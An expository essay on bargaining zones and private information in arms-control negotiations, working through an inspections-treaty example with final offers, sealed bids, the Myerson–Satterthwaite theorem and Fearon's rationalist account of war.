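# Bargaining zones when each side can only estimate the other's limit: arms control and limits on frontier technology

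## Limits, bargaining zones and what each side knows

In a negotiation, the bargaining zone is the set of terms that both parties prefer to having no agreement. Each party's limit, or reservation point, is the worst set of terms it would accept rather than have no agreement, and the zone lies between the two limits. If no terms fall within both limits, the zone is empty, and even skilled negotiators cannot reach a deal that both parties would willingly sign. The idea was developed for house sales, lawsuits and strikes, but it applies just as well to two hostile states negotiating a cap on missiles or on a technology that both fear. Each state knows its own limit but has to guess at the other's, and the other has good reason to mislead it.

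*Is a Nuclear Deal with Iran Possible?* (Sebenius and Singh, 2012) explains the bargaining zone with the sale of a house. A buyer can pay at most $400,000. If the owner cares only about price and already has a firm offer of $500,000, no price suits both. If the competing offer is $375,000, any price between $375,000 and $400,000 suits both, though they may still fail to agree. The paper's main subject is the nuclear talks with Tehran. Analysts had argued for years about back channels, deadlines and formats, but had mostly not asked whether any terms existed that both governments would prefer to a breakdown.

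The concept comes from negotiation analysis, a field that gives practical advice to negotiators. Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, traces the field to two books: *Games and Decisions* (1957), in which Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa questioned how far game theory could explain actual dealings, and Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He credits Raiffa's *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) with the first overall synthesis, which Sebenius and David Lax systematized in a 1986 book. The field differs from much of game theory in what it assumes the parties know. Sebenius's review *Negotiation Analysis* (1992) drops the usual assumption that every element of the game is common knowledge. It looks at how each move changes the parties' perceptions of the zone and puts less weight on finding a single equilibrium.

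### Where a limit comes from

A party's limit depends on its no-agreement outcome, which is what it expects if the talks fail. Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, argues that a party should accept no deal worth less to it than the expected value of what would follow its refusal. The course of action it would take after refusing is commonly called its BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Sebenius argues that even negotiators who complain of having no alternative do have one, though it may be unpleasant, because refusing a deal always leads to some outcome, such as prison or more talks.

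Suppose a state is weighing a treaty that would let foreign inspectors visit its military sites. Without the treaty, it sees an even chance of an arms race, in which it would lose 12 units, or an uneasy standoff, in which it would lose 2. Its expected loss without an agreement is therefore 7. The treaty would prevent both losses, but the state would lose 1 unit from each inspection, so it should accept at most seven. If its intelligence service then lowers its estimate of the chance of an arms race to one in five, the expected loss without an agreement falls to 4 (0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2), and the state's limit falls to four inspections, even though the treaty's text hasn't changed.

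A party sets its limit by what it believes will happen without an agreement, whether or not it is right. A litigant who is certain of winning in court may leave no zone for a settlement, even if the case is weak. Between rivals, the two sides' no-agreement outcomes also depend on each other. A homeowner can turn to another buyer, but two states in an arms race still face each other if talks fail, and what either can expect then depends on what the other does next. For this reason, Sebenius warns against treating the alternative as an outside option independent of the other side.

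A stated position differs from a limit, and Sebenius and Singh include the two among the factors that discussions of the Iran talks tend to confuse. A host that could accept seven inspections has good reason to say three, because it will probably have to admit fewer inspectors if the other side believes it. The other side knows this and discounts the claim. A firm offer of three shows little more than that the limit is at least three. Raiffa (2003), in *Negotiation Analysis Supplement*, describes a common middle ground in which negotiators tell the truth but hide their bottom lines. Expecting even that much candour between rivals is optimistic. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of arms races of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, lists strategic misrepresentation and imperfect intelligence among the sources of uncertainty, so a state cannot count on its spies to correct what its rival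 tells it.

### Arms control as a bargain between enemies

Schelling and Morton Halperin gave arms control its most widely used definition in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). As Vaynman quotes it in *Enemies in Agreement*, the term covers all military cooperation between "potential enemies in the interest of reducing the likelihood of war", containing any war that breaks out, and lowering the political and economic burden of staying ready for one. Michael Krepon's *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) reproduces a longer passage in which Schelling and Halperin argue that the military relation between enemies is never pure opposition, since both want to avoid a war that neither seeks. In bargaining terms, they were claiming that a bargaining zone can exist between enemies.

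Unlike the buyer and seller of a house, the parties to an arms control bargain are actual or potential adversaries, and each gives up some military activity because it expects the other to hold back too. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control an oxymoron. Restraint does not have to mean fewer weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, an early article in *Operations Research*, leaves open whether the level of armament must fall.

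The other difference is that when talks between nations break down, there is often no higher authority to settle the matter, as Raiffa observes in *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation*. This is also true after an agreement is signed, so a cheated state has to detect the violation and respond to it alone, whereas a cheated house buyer can sue. Much of arms control is therefore an argument about inspections, especially since states can often develop new weapons in secret, as Vaynman points out.

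Such agreements are uncommon. Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. Her count includes terms that victors imposed on defeated enemies, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so agreements that both sides entered freely are even rarer.

### A treaty with one open term

Suppose two states have settled everything in a treaty except the number of inspections per year, x, which can be anything from 0 to 10. (A similar number was a central issue in the test-ban talks that ended in 1963.) The demanding state fears secret violations and wants more inspections. The host has to let the inspectors in and wants fewer. According to Vaynman, a host would mind inspections because they cost money and because inspectors may see things outside the treaty's scope that would help an adversary in a later war.

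The demanding state needs at least *a* inspections, and the host accepts at most *b*. Both limits come from comparing a treaty with no agreement. In units of one inspection, a treaty with *x* inspections is worth *t* + *x* to the demanding state, and failure is worth *n*. The demanding state signs if *t* + *x* is at least *n*, so *a* = *n* − *t*. For the host, the treaty is worth *T* − *x* and failure is worth *N*. The host signs if *x* is at most *T* − *N*, so *b* = *T* − *N*. The gain over no treaty is then *x* − *a* for the demanding state and *b* − *x* for the host. Both gains are 0 if the talks fail, because failure is the baseline. Failure may still be ruinous for both states, but *a* and *b* already reflect that.

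The two gains add up to b − a, whatever x is, so the number of inspections only determines how the sides divide the joint gain. If a is 3 and b is 7, there are 4 units to share. Five inspections give each side 2, and six give the demanding state 3 and the host 1. If a is 7 and b is 3, the total is −4, and every possible x leaves at least one side worse off than no treaty. A zone therefore exists if and only if a ≤ b. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, calls the second case a negative bargaining range and notes that the parties will not settle unless at least one changes its reservation point.

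The calculation so far assumes that both limits are known. In practice each limit is private information. The demanding state knows a, the host knows b, and each can only estimate the other's. Game theorists treat each possible version of a party as a separate type. A host with b = 3 and a host with b = 7 are two types of the same state, and the demanding state does not know which one it faces. The probabilities it assigns to them before the talks begin are its prior belief. Vaynman uses the simplest version, with two types of adversary, one strongly tempted to violate a deal and one only weakly tempted. The observer is most uncertain when it thinks the two types are equally likely. At 90 to 10 in either direction it has a firm opinion, which may be wrong. Raiffa's supplement sorts bargaining problems into those where both parties know each other's limit, those where only one does, and those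 where neither does but they share the same probabilities.

The inspections treaty falls in the last group. Let a and b be independent, each equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10. Each possible pair of limits is then a point in a square with a along the bottom and b up the side. The pairs with a zone lie above the diagonal and fill half the square, so a zone exists half the time. When it does, its average width is 10/3, or a little over three inspections.

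Half is the estimate of an outsider who knows neither limit. Each state knows its own, and that changes the odds. A demanding state with limit a puts the chance of a zone at 1 − a/10:

| Demanding state's limit (a) | Chance that a zone exists | Host's limit, if a zone exists | Average width of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | between 2 and 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 50% | between 5 and 10 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | between 8 and 10 | 1 |

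For the host, the chance that a zone exists is b/10. Two states can therefore enter the same talks with very different expectations even though both are reasoning correctly. If a is 2 and b is 3, the demanding state thinks a zone is 80% likely and the host thinks it is 30% likely. In this case a zone does exist, and it is one inspection wide.

### Whether a zone exists and where it lies

The uniform example combines uncertainty about whether a deal is possible with uncertainty about where it would fall. To separate them, suppose both sides know that a is 6, while the host's limit is equally likely to be 5 or 7. The zone runs from 6 to 7 if the limit is 7, and there is no zone if it is 5. The demanding state therefore knows that any deal would fall between 6 and 7, but not whether a deal is possible. Its main decision is how to divide its effort between the talks and preparing for their failure.

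Now let a be 2 and the host's limit either 4 or 10. A bargaining zone certainly exists, because both possible limits are above 2, but the demanding state cannot tell whether it ends at 4 or 10. Either type of host would accept four inspections. Ten would give the demanding state far more, but only a host with a limit of 10 would agree, so by asking for ten the demanding state may lose a treaty that both sides wanted.

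Knowing that a zone exists can be of little help in finding it. If a mediator in the uniform example has seen both limits and truthfully reports only that a ≤ b, the two states might try the midpoint of five inspections. This compromise works only if a is at most 5 and b is at least 5, which is true of a quarter of all pairs and half of the pairs with a zone. In the other half, it fails even though acceptable terms exist. The compromise would be safe if the possible limits were further apart. With a between 0 and 4 and b between 6 and 10, every type would accept five inspections, and the states could disagree only over who gains more.

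Outsiders have to estimate both sides' limits, and they can learn more from a signed treaty than from a failed negotiation. If both sides signed freely, each thought the treaty was better than no agreement at the time. When talks fail, the zone may have been empty, or the parties may have missed it. Sebenius and Singh judged that, at least through the summer of 2012, Iran's leaders preferred their options without a deal to any deal they were likely to be offered. Iran and six world powers reached an agreement on July 14, 2015, after disputes that, according to Litwak's *Iran's Nuclear Chess*, included how intrusive the inspections should be. The agreement alone doesn't show whether the zone opened in between or the estimate was too pessimistic from the start.

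### What the example assumes

Real treaties have more than one open term, and that matters most when the zone looks empty. Raiffa's supplement describes how parties with no zone on a single issue can sometimes reach a deal by using differences in their forecasts, attitudes to risk or patience. Suppose the demanding state's minimum, a, is 6 inspections a year and the host's maximum, b, is 4, so no fixed number works. The states could agree on two inspections in an ordinary year and eight in a year when sensors pick up something suspicious. If the host puts the chance of an alarm at 10%, it expects 2.6 inspections a year, well under its maximum. If the demanding state puts the chance at 70%, it expects 6.2, just over its minimum.

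The values are also linear, so the tenth inspection is worth as much to the demanding state as the first and burdens the host as much as the first. Both assumptions are unlikely to hold. The first visit of the year probably deters more cheating than the tenth, and one visit to a sensitive laboratory may burden a host more than nine visits to airfields. Nonlinear values would change the size of the gains but not the test a ≤ b, as long as one side always wants more inspections and the other always wants fewer.

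The assumption that each state knows its own limit is harder to defend. Sebenius and Singh concede that the preferences on both sides of the Iran talks were often vague and contested, and that neither government was a single actor. In October 2009, Iranian negotiators in Vienna appeared to accept a nuclear fuel swap, but leaders in Tehran then rejected it. Democracies with large staffs can also be unsure of their own limits. Vaynman's book opens in September 1987, three months before the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, when Ronald Reagan's advisers brought him the unresolved issues. The first issue on the list was how much verification to require, and the advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate at all.

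## Why feasible agreements fail when limits are private

Two states can have a bargaining zone and still fail to sign an agreement, even if neither makes a mistake. Each has to weigh better terms against the risk of refusal, and the demand that is best on average will sometimes exceed the other side's limit.

The inspections treaty lets us calculate how often this happens. As before, the demanding state needs at least *a* inspections per year and the host accepts at most *b*. A treaty with *x* inspections gives the demanding state a gain of *x* − *a* and the host a gain of *b* − *x*. Fractional numbers are averages, so 3.5 inspections per year means seven every two years.

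### One final offer

Suppose the demanding state names a number, x, and the host can only accept or refuse. The host accepts if b is at least x, so the demanding state chooses x to maximise (x − a) times the chance that b is at least x.

Suppose the demanding state will accept no fewer than a = 2 inspections, and the most the host will accept, b, is equally likely to lie anywhere from 3 to 5. Every possible host would accept three inspections, so the demanding state knows that a zone exists. Asking for three gives it a sure gain of 1. If it asks for a higher number, x, the chance of acceptance is (5 − x)/2 and the expected gain is (x − 2)(5 − x)/2. The demanding state therefore does best by asking for 3.5, which gives an expected gain of 1.125. A quarter of possible hosts refuse that offer, even though both states would have preferred a treaty with three inspections to no treaty.

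If b instead lies between 3.5 and 4.5, the host's average limit is the same as before, but the demanding state can estimate the limit more precisely. The best offer is now 3.5, which every possible host accepts. Asking for 3.6 would raise the gain from 1.5 to 1.6, but a tenth of hosts would refuse, so the expected gain would fall to 1.44. When b is uniform, the safe offer, which every possible host accepts, is best if the distance from a to the host's lowest possible limit is at least as large as the spread of possible limits. The first case doesn't meet this condition, because the distance is 1 and the spread is 2. The second does, with a distance of 1.5 and a spread of 1.

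If both limits are uniformly distributed from 0 to 10, the best offer is (10 + a)/2, halfway between the demanding state's own limit, a, and the highest limit the host could have. Loertscher and Marx (2024), in *Bargaining among partners*, derive the same rule for limits between 0 and 1. A demanding state with a limit of 2 asks for six inspections. The chance that a zone exists is 80%, but the chance that the host will accept six is only 40%, so half of the feasible treaties fail. The proportion is the same for every a. For any given a, the treaties that fail are those with the narrowest zones, so the two states together lose only a quarter of the possible gains.

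### Both sides name a number

A final offer lets only one side propose terms. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a more even procedure in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), in which both sides submit sealed offers. In the treaty example, the demanding state names D and the host names H at the same time. If H is at least D, they sign a treaty at the midpoint, (D + H)/2. Otherwise there is no treaty.

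Neither state should name its true limit. Suppose the demanding state expects the host's number to be evenly spread up to some maximum h. If it raises D by a small amount, it gains half that amount whenever H is above D, and the likelihood of this is proportional to h − D. It also loses the treaty with any host that would have named almost exactly D, and that treaty would have been worth D − a. The best D balances the two effects:

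(h − D)/2 = D − a, so D = (2a + h)/3.

The host's problem is the mirror image. If d is the lowest number a demanding state would name, the host should name H = (2b + d)/3. The host names its highest number when b is 10, so h = (20 + d)/3. The demanding state names its lowest when a is 0, so d = h/3. Solving the two equations gives h = 7.5 and d = 2.5, and the strategies are

D = 2a/3 + 2.5 and H = 2b/3 + 5/6.

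Each strategy is the best reply to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium. The states sign a treaty only if H is at least D, which requires the zone, b − a, to be at least 2.5 inspections wide. If a is 3 and b is 7, they name 4.5 and 5.5 and settle on 5 inspections. If b is 5 instead, they name 4.5 and about 4.2, and the talks fail even though the zone is two inspections wide.

A zone exists for 50% of all pairs of limits, and a zone of at least 2.5 exists for 28% of all pairs, so the procedure produces 56% of the feasible treaties. It realises 84% of the possible gains because the treaties that fail would have been worth about 1.2 inspections on average, compared with 5 for those that succeed.

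Even when the talks fail, each side can work out the other's limit from its offer. Each side's number depends only on its own limit, so a host that sees D = 4.5 can work out that a is 3, and the demanding state can work out b from H. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, calculate that with probability 7/32 the offers reveal a zone too narrow for the rule to allow a deal. Both sides then know that acceptable terms exist, but the procedure requires them to walk away. If they expected to reopen the talks, they would have named different numbers. Two governments with no higher authority over them would find it hard to keep a commitment to walk away.

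The same procedure also has worse equilibria. Each side might name five whenever it can accept five, and otherwise name a number the other side could never accept. If each expects this of the other, neither can do better by changing its own number, and half of the feasible treaties fail. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, a report on eight experiments, describes many equilibria that differ widely in efficiency. The 84% figure therefore applies to one equilibrium, and the states would have to coordinate on it.

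### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A cleverer procedure might seem able to rescue the remaining treaties. The states could hire a mediator, make several rounds of offers or draw lots. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no such procedure can rescue all of them. In the terms of the treaty, the theorem assumes the following:

- Two parties bargain over a single agreement, which they either sign or do not sign.
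- Each party knows its own limit, and the other party's secret has no effect on it (private values).
- The two limits are independent, so a party's own limit gives it no clue to the other's.
- Each limit can fall anywhere in a continuous range without gaps, and the ranges overlap so that a zone is possible but not certain.
- The prior beliefs are common knowledge.
- Both parties are risk-neutral, and every extra inspection adds the same amount to one side's gain and takes the same amount from the other's.
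- The parties play a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each does the best it can given its beliefs and the other's strategy.
- Participation is voluntary, so no party that knows its own limit expects to do worse than it would with no agreement.
- No outsider adds anything to the bargain.

Under these assumptions, no mechanism can ensure that the two sides always agree when a bargaining zone exists and never agree when one does not. This holds however skilled the negotiators are and however likely a zone is, unless one is certain.

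The proof can cover every possible procedure because of the revelation principle. If each state confidentially told a trusted mediator its limit, and the mediator then played the strategy that the state would have played in the real talks, the outcome would be the same. A state that gained by lying to the mediator would also have gained by changing its strategy in the real talks, which is impossible if that strategy was already its best. It is therefore enough to study procedures in which the parties report their limits and honesty is an equilibrium.

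### Why honest reports cost too much

A state exaggerates its limit because its report affects the terms it gets. A mechanism could remove this incentive by making each state's terms depend only on the other's report. Suppose the demanding state says it needs at least a inspections and the host says it can accept at most b. If a is no greater than b, the demanding state receives b inspections, but the host admits only a. Each state's own report then affects only whether there is a treaty, so each does best to report honestly. If the demanding state overstates its need, it gets no extra inspections and may lose a treaty it wanted.

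Under this scheme, each state gains b − a, which is the whole joint gain from the treaty, so together they receive twice the gain the treaty produces. If a is 3 and b is 7, the demanding state must receive seven inspections while the host admits three, and somebody else has to supply the other four.

The mechanism could try to recover the shortfall by charging each state a fee to take part. In the uniform example, a demanding state with a limit of 10 expects no gain from the talks, so it would refuse to pay. If the fee applied only to states with lower limits, they would all claim a limit of 10 to avoid it. A host with a limit of 0 likewise expects no gain, so the mechanism cannot charge hosts either. The expected shortfall therefore equals the whole expected gain, 10/6 or about 1.67 inspections per negotiation.

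Ausubel and colleagues explain why the problem extends beyond this scheme. Once a mechanism determines which pairs of limits lead to a treaty, the requirement that honest reporting be in each party's interest fixes the party's expected gain at each possible limit, up to a constant. Every efficient mechanism that meets this requirement therefore gives the parties the same expected gains as this scheme, plus or minus a fixed fee. If the ranges of limits overlap only in part, even parties with the least favorable limits expect some gain and will pay a small fee, but the fees never cover the shortfall.

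### The most that any procedure can achieve

The same reasoning shows how many treaties must fail in the uniform example. A demanding state can always claim that its limit is slightly higher than it is. It will report truthfully only if its expected gain rises as its true limit falls, at a rate equal to its chance of getting a treaty. A treaty with a demanding state whose limit is a therefore raises the gain that the mechanism must provide to every type with a lower limit. Those types make up a fraction a/10 of the total. Summed over all types, the demanding state's required gain averages a per signed treaty. For the host, the corresponding amount is 10 − b.

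The treaties themselves produce only b − a. So, on average over the signed treaties,

b − a ≥ a + (10 − b), or b − a ≥ 5.

The zones in signed treaties must be at least five inspections wide on average. If the states signed every feasible treaty, the average would be only 3.33, so some feasible treaties must fail. Losing those with the narrowest zones reduces the total gain least and raises the average most. If only zones wider than some cutoff c lead to a treaty, their average width is c + (10 − c)/3, which reaches 5 when c is 2.5.

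This cutoff is the same as in the equilibrium where both sides name a number and split the difference. Myerson and Satterthwaite conclude that, when limits are uniformly distributed, no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game gives the two sides a higher expected total gain. As long as the assumptions hold, a better mediator or a longer agenda would not raise the 84%.

The loss depends on the priors. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that the best mechanism secures at least half of the possible gains whatever the two independent priors are, and that for some priors no mechanism secures more. Earlier research had placed this worst case between about 32% and 74%. Simpler procedures have weaker guarantees. If a coin toss decides which side makes a final offer, the states still realise 75% of the gains in the uniform example, but the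 guarantee that Liu and colleagues cite for all priors is about 32%. *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) notes that earlier work found cases below one half. These figures describe what a procedure could achieve, and real negotiators may achieve less. Larsen studied this question in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, using about 265,000 negotiations over used cars.

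### Fixing the number in advance

A practical weakness of the best mechanism is that it depends on the exact priors. A treaty office designing it would need to know what each government believes about the other, and small errors could spoil the incentives. A more robust rule would make honesty each side's best strategy whatever the other side believes or does.

Without outside help, the only deterministic rule that gives neither side a reason to misreport its limit is a number of inspections fixed in advance, which both sides can accept or refuse. If a side's report affected its own terms, it would shade the report. Since both sides face the same number of inspections, that number cannot depend on either report. *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) gives a version of this argument for prices. The sides can also draw the number by lot. Čopič and Ponsatí, in *Ex-post constrained-efficient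 bilateral trade with risk-averse traders*, find that for risk-neutral parties the efficient robust rules amount to such lotteries.

In the uniform example, the best fixed number is the midpoint of five. The half of the feasible treaties that it produces are worth three quarters of the possible gains. The table sets it beside the other procedures, with all gains as a share of what the states could get if they signed every feasible treaty:

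| Procedure | Feasible treaties signed | Demanding state's gain | Host's gain | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final offer by the demanding state | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Both name a number (linear equilibrium) | 56% | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Five inspections, accept or refuse | 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |

A demanding state that can make a final offer has no reason to switch to the procedure with the smallest loss, because its own expected gain would fall from 50% to 42%. The distribution of bargaining power therefore affects how many treaties the states sign as well as who benefits from them.

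Fixed numbers do reasonably well with uniform priors, but there are priors for which they secure almost nothing. *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best fixed price always secures at least 73.8% of total welfare. That total includes the value of the object the seller already owns, whereas a treaty creates value only if the states sign it, so the paper's results for the gains alone are more relevant. If the possible gains are as large as what the seller starts with, a fixed price guarantees 54% of them. If they are a tenth as large, it guarantees 36%, and at a hundredth 26%. The hardest cases involve a buyer that is almost certainly ordinary but has a tiny chance of placing an enormous value on the object. The equivalent host would probably tolerate a few inspections but has a tiny chance of tolerating hundreds. Fixed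 numbers do badly here because almost every host refuses a high number, while a low one is not enough for many demanding states.

A less conventional remedy is to let the host give up more than the demanding state receives. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) studies rules that destroy part of the buyer's payment. This waste doesn't help if the rule involves no chance, or if honesty only has to be best on average. But when honesty has to be best whatever the other side reports, a rule that combines waste with a lottery can leave both parties far better off than any fixed price. Because the two sides no longer face the same price, deals become possible for pairs of limits that no single price could serve. In a treaty, the waste might be shutting down a site during each visit, if this hurts the host without telling the inspectors anything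 more. However, these rules cannot guarantee any constant share of the possible gains for all priors.

### From a sale to a treaty

Myerson and Satterthwaite wrote about a seller, a buyer and a single object. The demanding state corresponds to the seller because it will not sign for fewer than *a* inspections, just as a seller will not sell a house below a certain price. The host corresponds to the buyer, but it accepts inspections instead of paying money.

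Arms control differs from a sale first in the form of payment. A dollar is worth the same to the person who pays it and the person who receives it, but inspecting a weapons laboratory may harm the host by exposing secrets far more than it benefits the other state by reassuring it. The theorem also allows payments when there is no sale, whereas a host admits no inspectors without a treaty. This second difference gives states fewer possible mechanisms than a buyer and seller have, so it cannot help them escape the theorem. The unequal value of concessions might help, since it can create gains from trading one kind of concession for another. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) includes international agreements among negotiations that cover several connected issues at once, though money still plays a central part in most of the negotiations it describes.

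Voluntary participation fits states better than it fits many private parties, because nobody can force a government to sign. The timing of consent also matters. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already designed mechanisms that reach every efficient deal without a subsidy, but a party that knows its limit beforehand may expect to lose by taking part. Such a mechanism could work for two states that committed to it before either knew its own limit. Once a government knows that the mechanism is likely to hurt it, it has good reason to withdraw.

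The assumption that the priors are common knowledge is implausible for rival intelligence services, but dropping it does not necessarily remove the problem. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) extends the impossibility beyond Bayesian equilibrium to a wider class of assumptions about how the parties reason. *Taste Projection in Bilateral Trade* examines a mistake that helps, in which parties overestimate how similar the other side is to themselves. When both name a number, a seller who makes this mistake asks for less than a fully rational seller would, and a buyer who makes it offers more than a fully rational buyer would. More deals succeed, but some feasible ones still fail.

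Competition also offers house sellers a remedy that rival states lack. According to Ausubel and colleagues, the loss from private information in a market with m buyers and m sellers shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m², so the loss with ten of each would be about a hundredth of the loss with one of each.

Repeated offers do not solve the problem either. Ausubel and colleagues show that if both sides discount the future at the same rate, the theorem still applies, but with delay instead of outright failure. The assumption of private values is a more serious difficulty. If a state's secret is its military strength, the secret also affects what its rival can expect without a treaty. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) approaches this problem with the same mathematical tools.

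### When every feasible treaty is within reach

Full efficiency is possible if some of the theorem's assumptions are relaxed. The simplest exception is a zone that is certain to exist. In the earlier case with a between 0 and 4 and b between 6 and 10, the states can agree to five inspections without revealing anything. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) studies parties whose secret is what they would get without a deal, as in the treaty. It finds that when any gain to one side means a loss to the other at a constant rate, any efficient and incentive-compatible outcome can come from a lottery that ignores what the parties say about their limits, which would suit governments that regard those limits as state secrets.

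Someone must still propose the five inspections, and a demanding state with the right to make a final offer would do so only if it had no better option. With these ranges, a state with a limit of 4 would ask for seven, and a quarter of hosts would refuse. Across all possible limits of the two states, one treaty in sixteen would fail. Loertscher and Marx find that a small gap between the two ranges is enough for efficiency only if the parties have similar bargaining power. If the gap is large enough, agreement is certain however bargaining power is divided.

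Gaps between a side's possible limits can also make agreement easier. In an example adapted from Myerson and Satterthwaite, a demanding state needs at least one or at least four inspections, and a host accepts either none or up to three. A bargaining zone exists only when the limits are one and three, and a fixed offer of two inspections then suits both sides. If even a small probability is spread over the values in between, full efficiency becomes impossible again. Arms control models with only two types of state, such as Vaynman's, may therefore make agreement look easier than it would be with a continuous range of limits.

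An outside subsidy can make full efficiency possible, but it must be large. In the uniform example, the smallest sufficient subsidy is worth 1.67 inspections per negotiation, which equals both the shortfall in the honest-reporting scheme and the total gain the two states could expect from all the feasible treaties. An ally or a group of neutral states might pay that much if it valued the treaty for its own reasons. It would have to pay in something both rivals want, such as trade or reactor fuel, and keep paying according to the rules even after learning how willing the two sides were to settle without help. A broker who maximises its own profit would make matters worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that such a broker arranges a deal only when the zone is at least half the width of the full range. With limits from 0 to 10, the zone must be at least five inspections wide, so three quarters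 of the feasible treaties fail.

Shared initial ownership weakens each party's incentive to lie about an object's value. A seller gains by overstating the value and a buyer by understating it. If both already own part of the object, neither knows whether it will end up buying or selling, so the two incentives offset each other. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners can then always transfer the whole object to the one who values it most, provided their shares are not too unequal. Ausubel and colleagues report that, for two partners with uniformly distributed values, this requires that neither own more than 78.9%. Loertscher and Marx add that, when the ranges of values overlap, the partners also need equal bargaining power.

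Two states could come close to this if they divided a quota of missile tests equally and then let one buy tests from the other. Each would know how much it valued a test but not whether it would be the buyer or the seller. The inspections treaty has no such symmetry, because the demanding state always wants more inspections and the host always wants fewer. The two states would also have to agree on the size of a quota before dividing it.

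The theorem can also fail when the two limits are correlated. A new missile defence, for example, might frighten both governments and make both more willing to compromise. Each state's limit is then evidence about the other's, and a mechanism can use this correlation to test whether a state is reporting its limit truthfully. Suppose a demanding state with a limit of 2 thinks there is an 80% chance that the host is lenient, while one with a limit of 6 puts the chance at 40%. The mechanism attaches a bet to any claim of 6, which wins the state 2 units if the host is strict and loses it 3 if the host is lenient. On average, a state whose limit is 6 breaks even (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0), but one whose limit is 2 loses 2 units by claiming 6 (0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2).

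Preston McAfee and Philip Reny showed in 1992 that, under a technical condition on the priors, bets of this sort can bring the outcome as close to full efficiency as the designer wants. If the limits are only weakly correlated, the bets must be very large, and an honest state can still lose them. Everyone also has to agree on how the limits are correlated. Rival governments would need an enforcer to collect the losses, and with one they would probably have less need for the treaty.

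The last exception concerns risk. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2015) drop the assumption that an extra unit of money is worth the same to a party however much it has. In their main example, the object is worth more to a party that also has more money. Suppose the seller has 60 units of money and the buyer has 40. A lottery gives the object and all 100 units to the seller with 60% probability and to the buyer otherwise. The seller's expected utility is the same as without a trade, and the buyer's is higher. Nobody gains by lying, because the lottery ignores what the parties report, and the outcome is efficient because the object and the money are worth most together. In the 2023 version, they argue that two parties can trade efficiently under realistic levels of risk aversion, despite substantial private information.

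It's hard to imagine a government staking its security on such a lottery. But risk aversion can also help simply by making states less willing to gamble on a high demand. Garratt and Pycia note Chatterjee and Samuelson's finding that their procedure approaches full efficiency as the parties become extremely risk-averse. The final-offer example shows why. With a at 2 and b between 3 and 5, a risk-neutral demanding state asks for 3.5 inspections and loses a quarter of the treaties. If it instead values a gain at its square root, so that the first unit matters more than later ones, it maximises √(x − 2) × (5 − x)/2. It then asks for 3 inspections, which every possible host accepts.

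This caution puts a side at a disadvantage when only that side shows it. In the sealed-offer procedure, the host's best number is (2b + d)/3, where d is the lowest number it expects from the demanding state. If the host believes its rival fears failure and will ask for little, it names a lower number. A government that fears a breakdown therefore has good reason to hide that fear.

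## When one side's secret changes the other side's limit

A secret about military strength affects both sides' limits, whereas a host's private reasons for disliking inspections affect only its own. If A has a new weapon that would win a war, B would do worse in a war than it expects, and would accept worse terms if it knew about the weapon. B can therefore be wrong about its own limit as well as A's. Game theorists call this situation interdependent values.

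### War as a costly lottery

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two rational states would ever fight. Both lose something by fighting, so both would do better to agree beforehand on a division that reflects their chances of winning. He argued that several standard explanations for war don't explain why states fail to reach such an agreement. The absence of a world government, for example, explains why nobody stops two states from fighting, but not why they can't find a bargain that both prefer to war.

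In his model, A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and x is the share that A receives. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs them cA and cB. A expects p − cA from a war, so it accepts no smaller share. B expects 1 − p − cB, so it concedes at most p + cB. The bargaining zone therefore runs

from p − cA to p + cB,

and its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war. As long as war is costly, a zone exists. Fearon illustrates this with two parties who can divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the zone moves up by $30 but stays just as wide.

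The result holds only if the states can divide the issue. Fearon thinks few issues are truly indivisible, because states can usually add money or other concessions to a deal. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and in principle the candidates could have taken turns. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible issues are really commitment problems. Two claimants could draw lots for a throne, but only if the loser would honour the outcome. Fearon also assumes that leaders do not prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share of the same average value. He considers this plausible for nearly all leaders, with Hitler a possible exception.

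His remaining assumption is that there is one true probability of victory, even if the states estimate it differently. Different estimates can keep them from seeing the zone. If both parties in the $100 example are certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, so no split satisfies both. In general, this happens when their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 + cA + cB.

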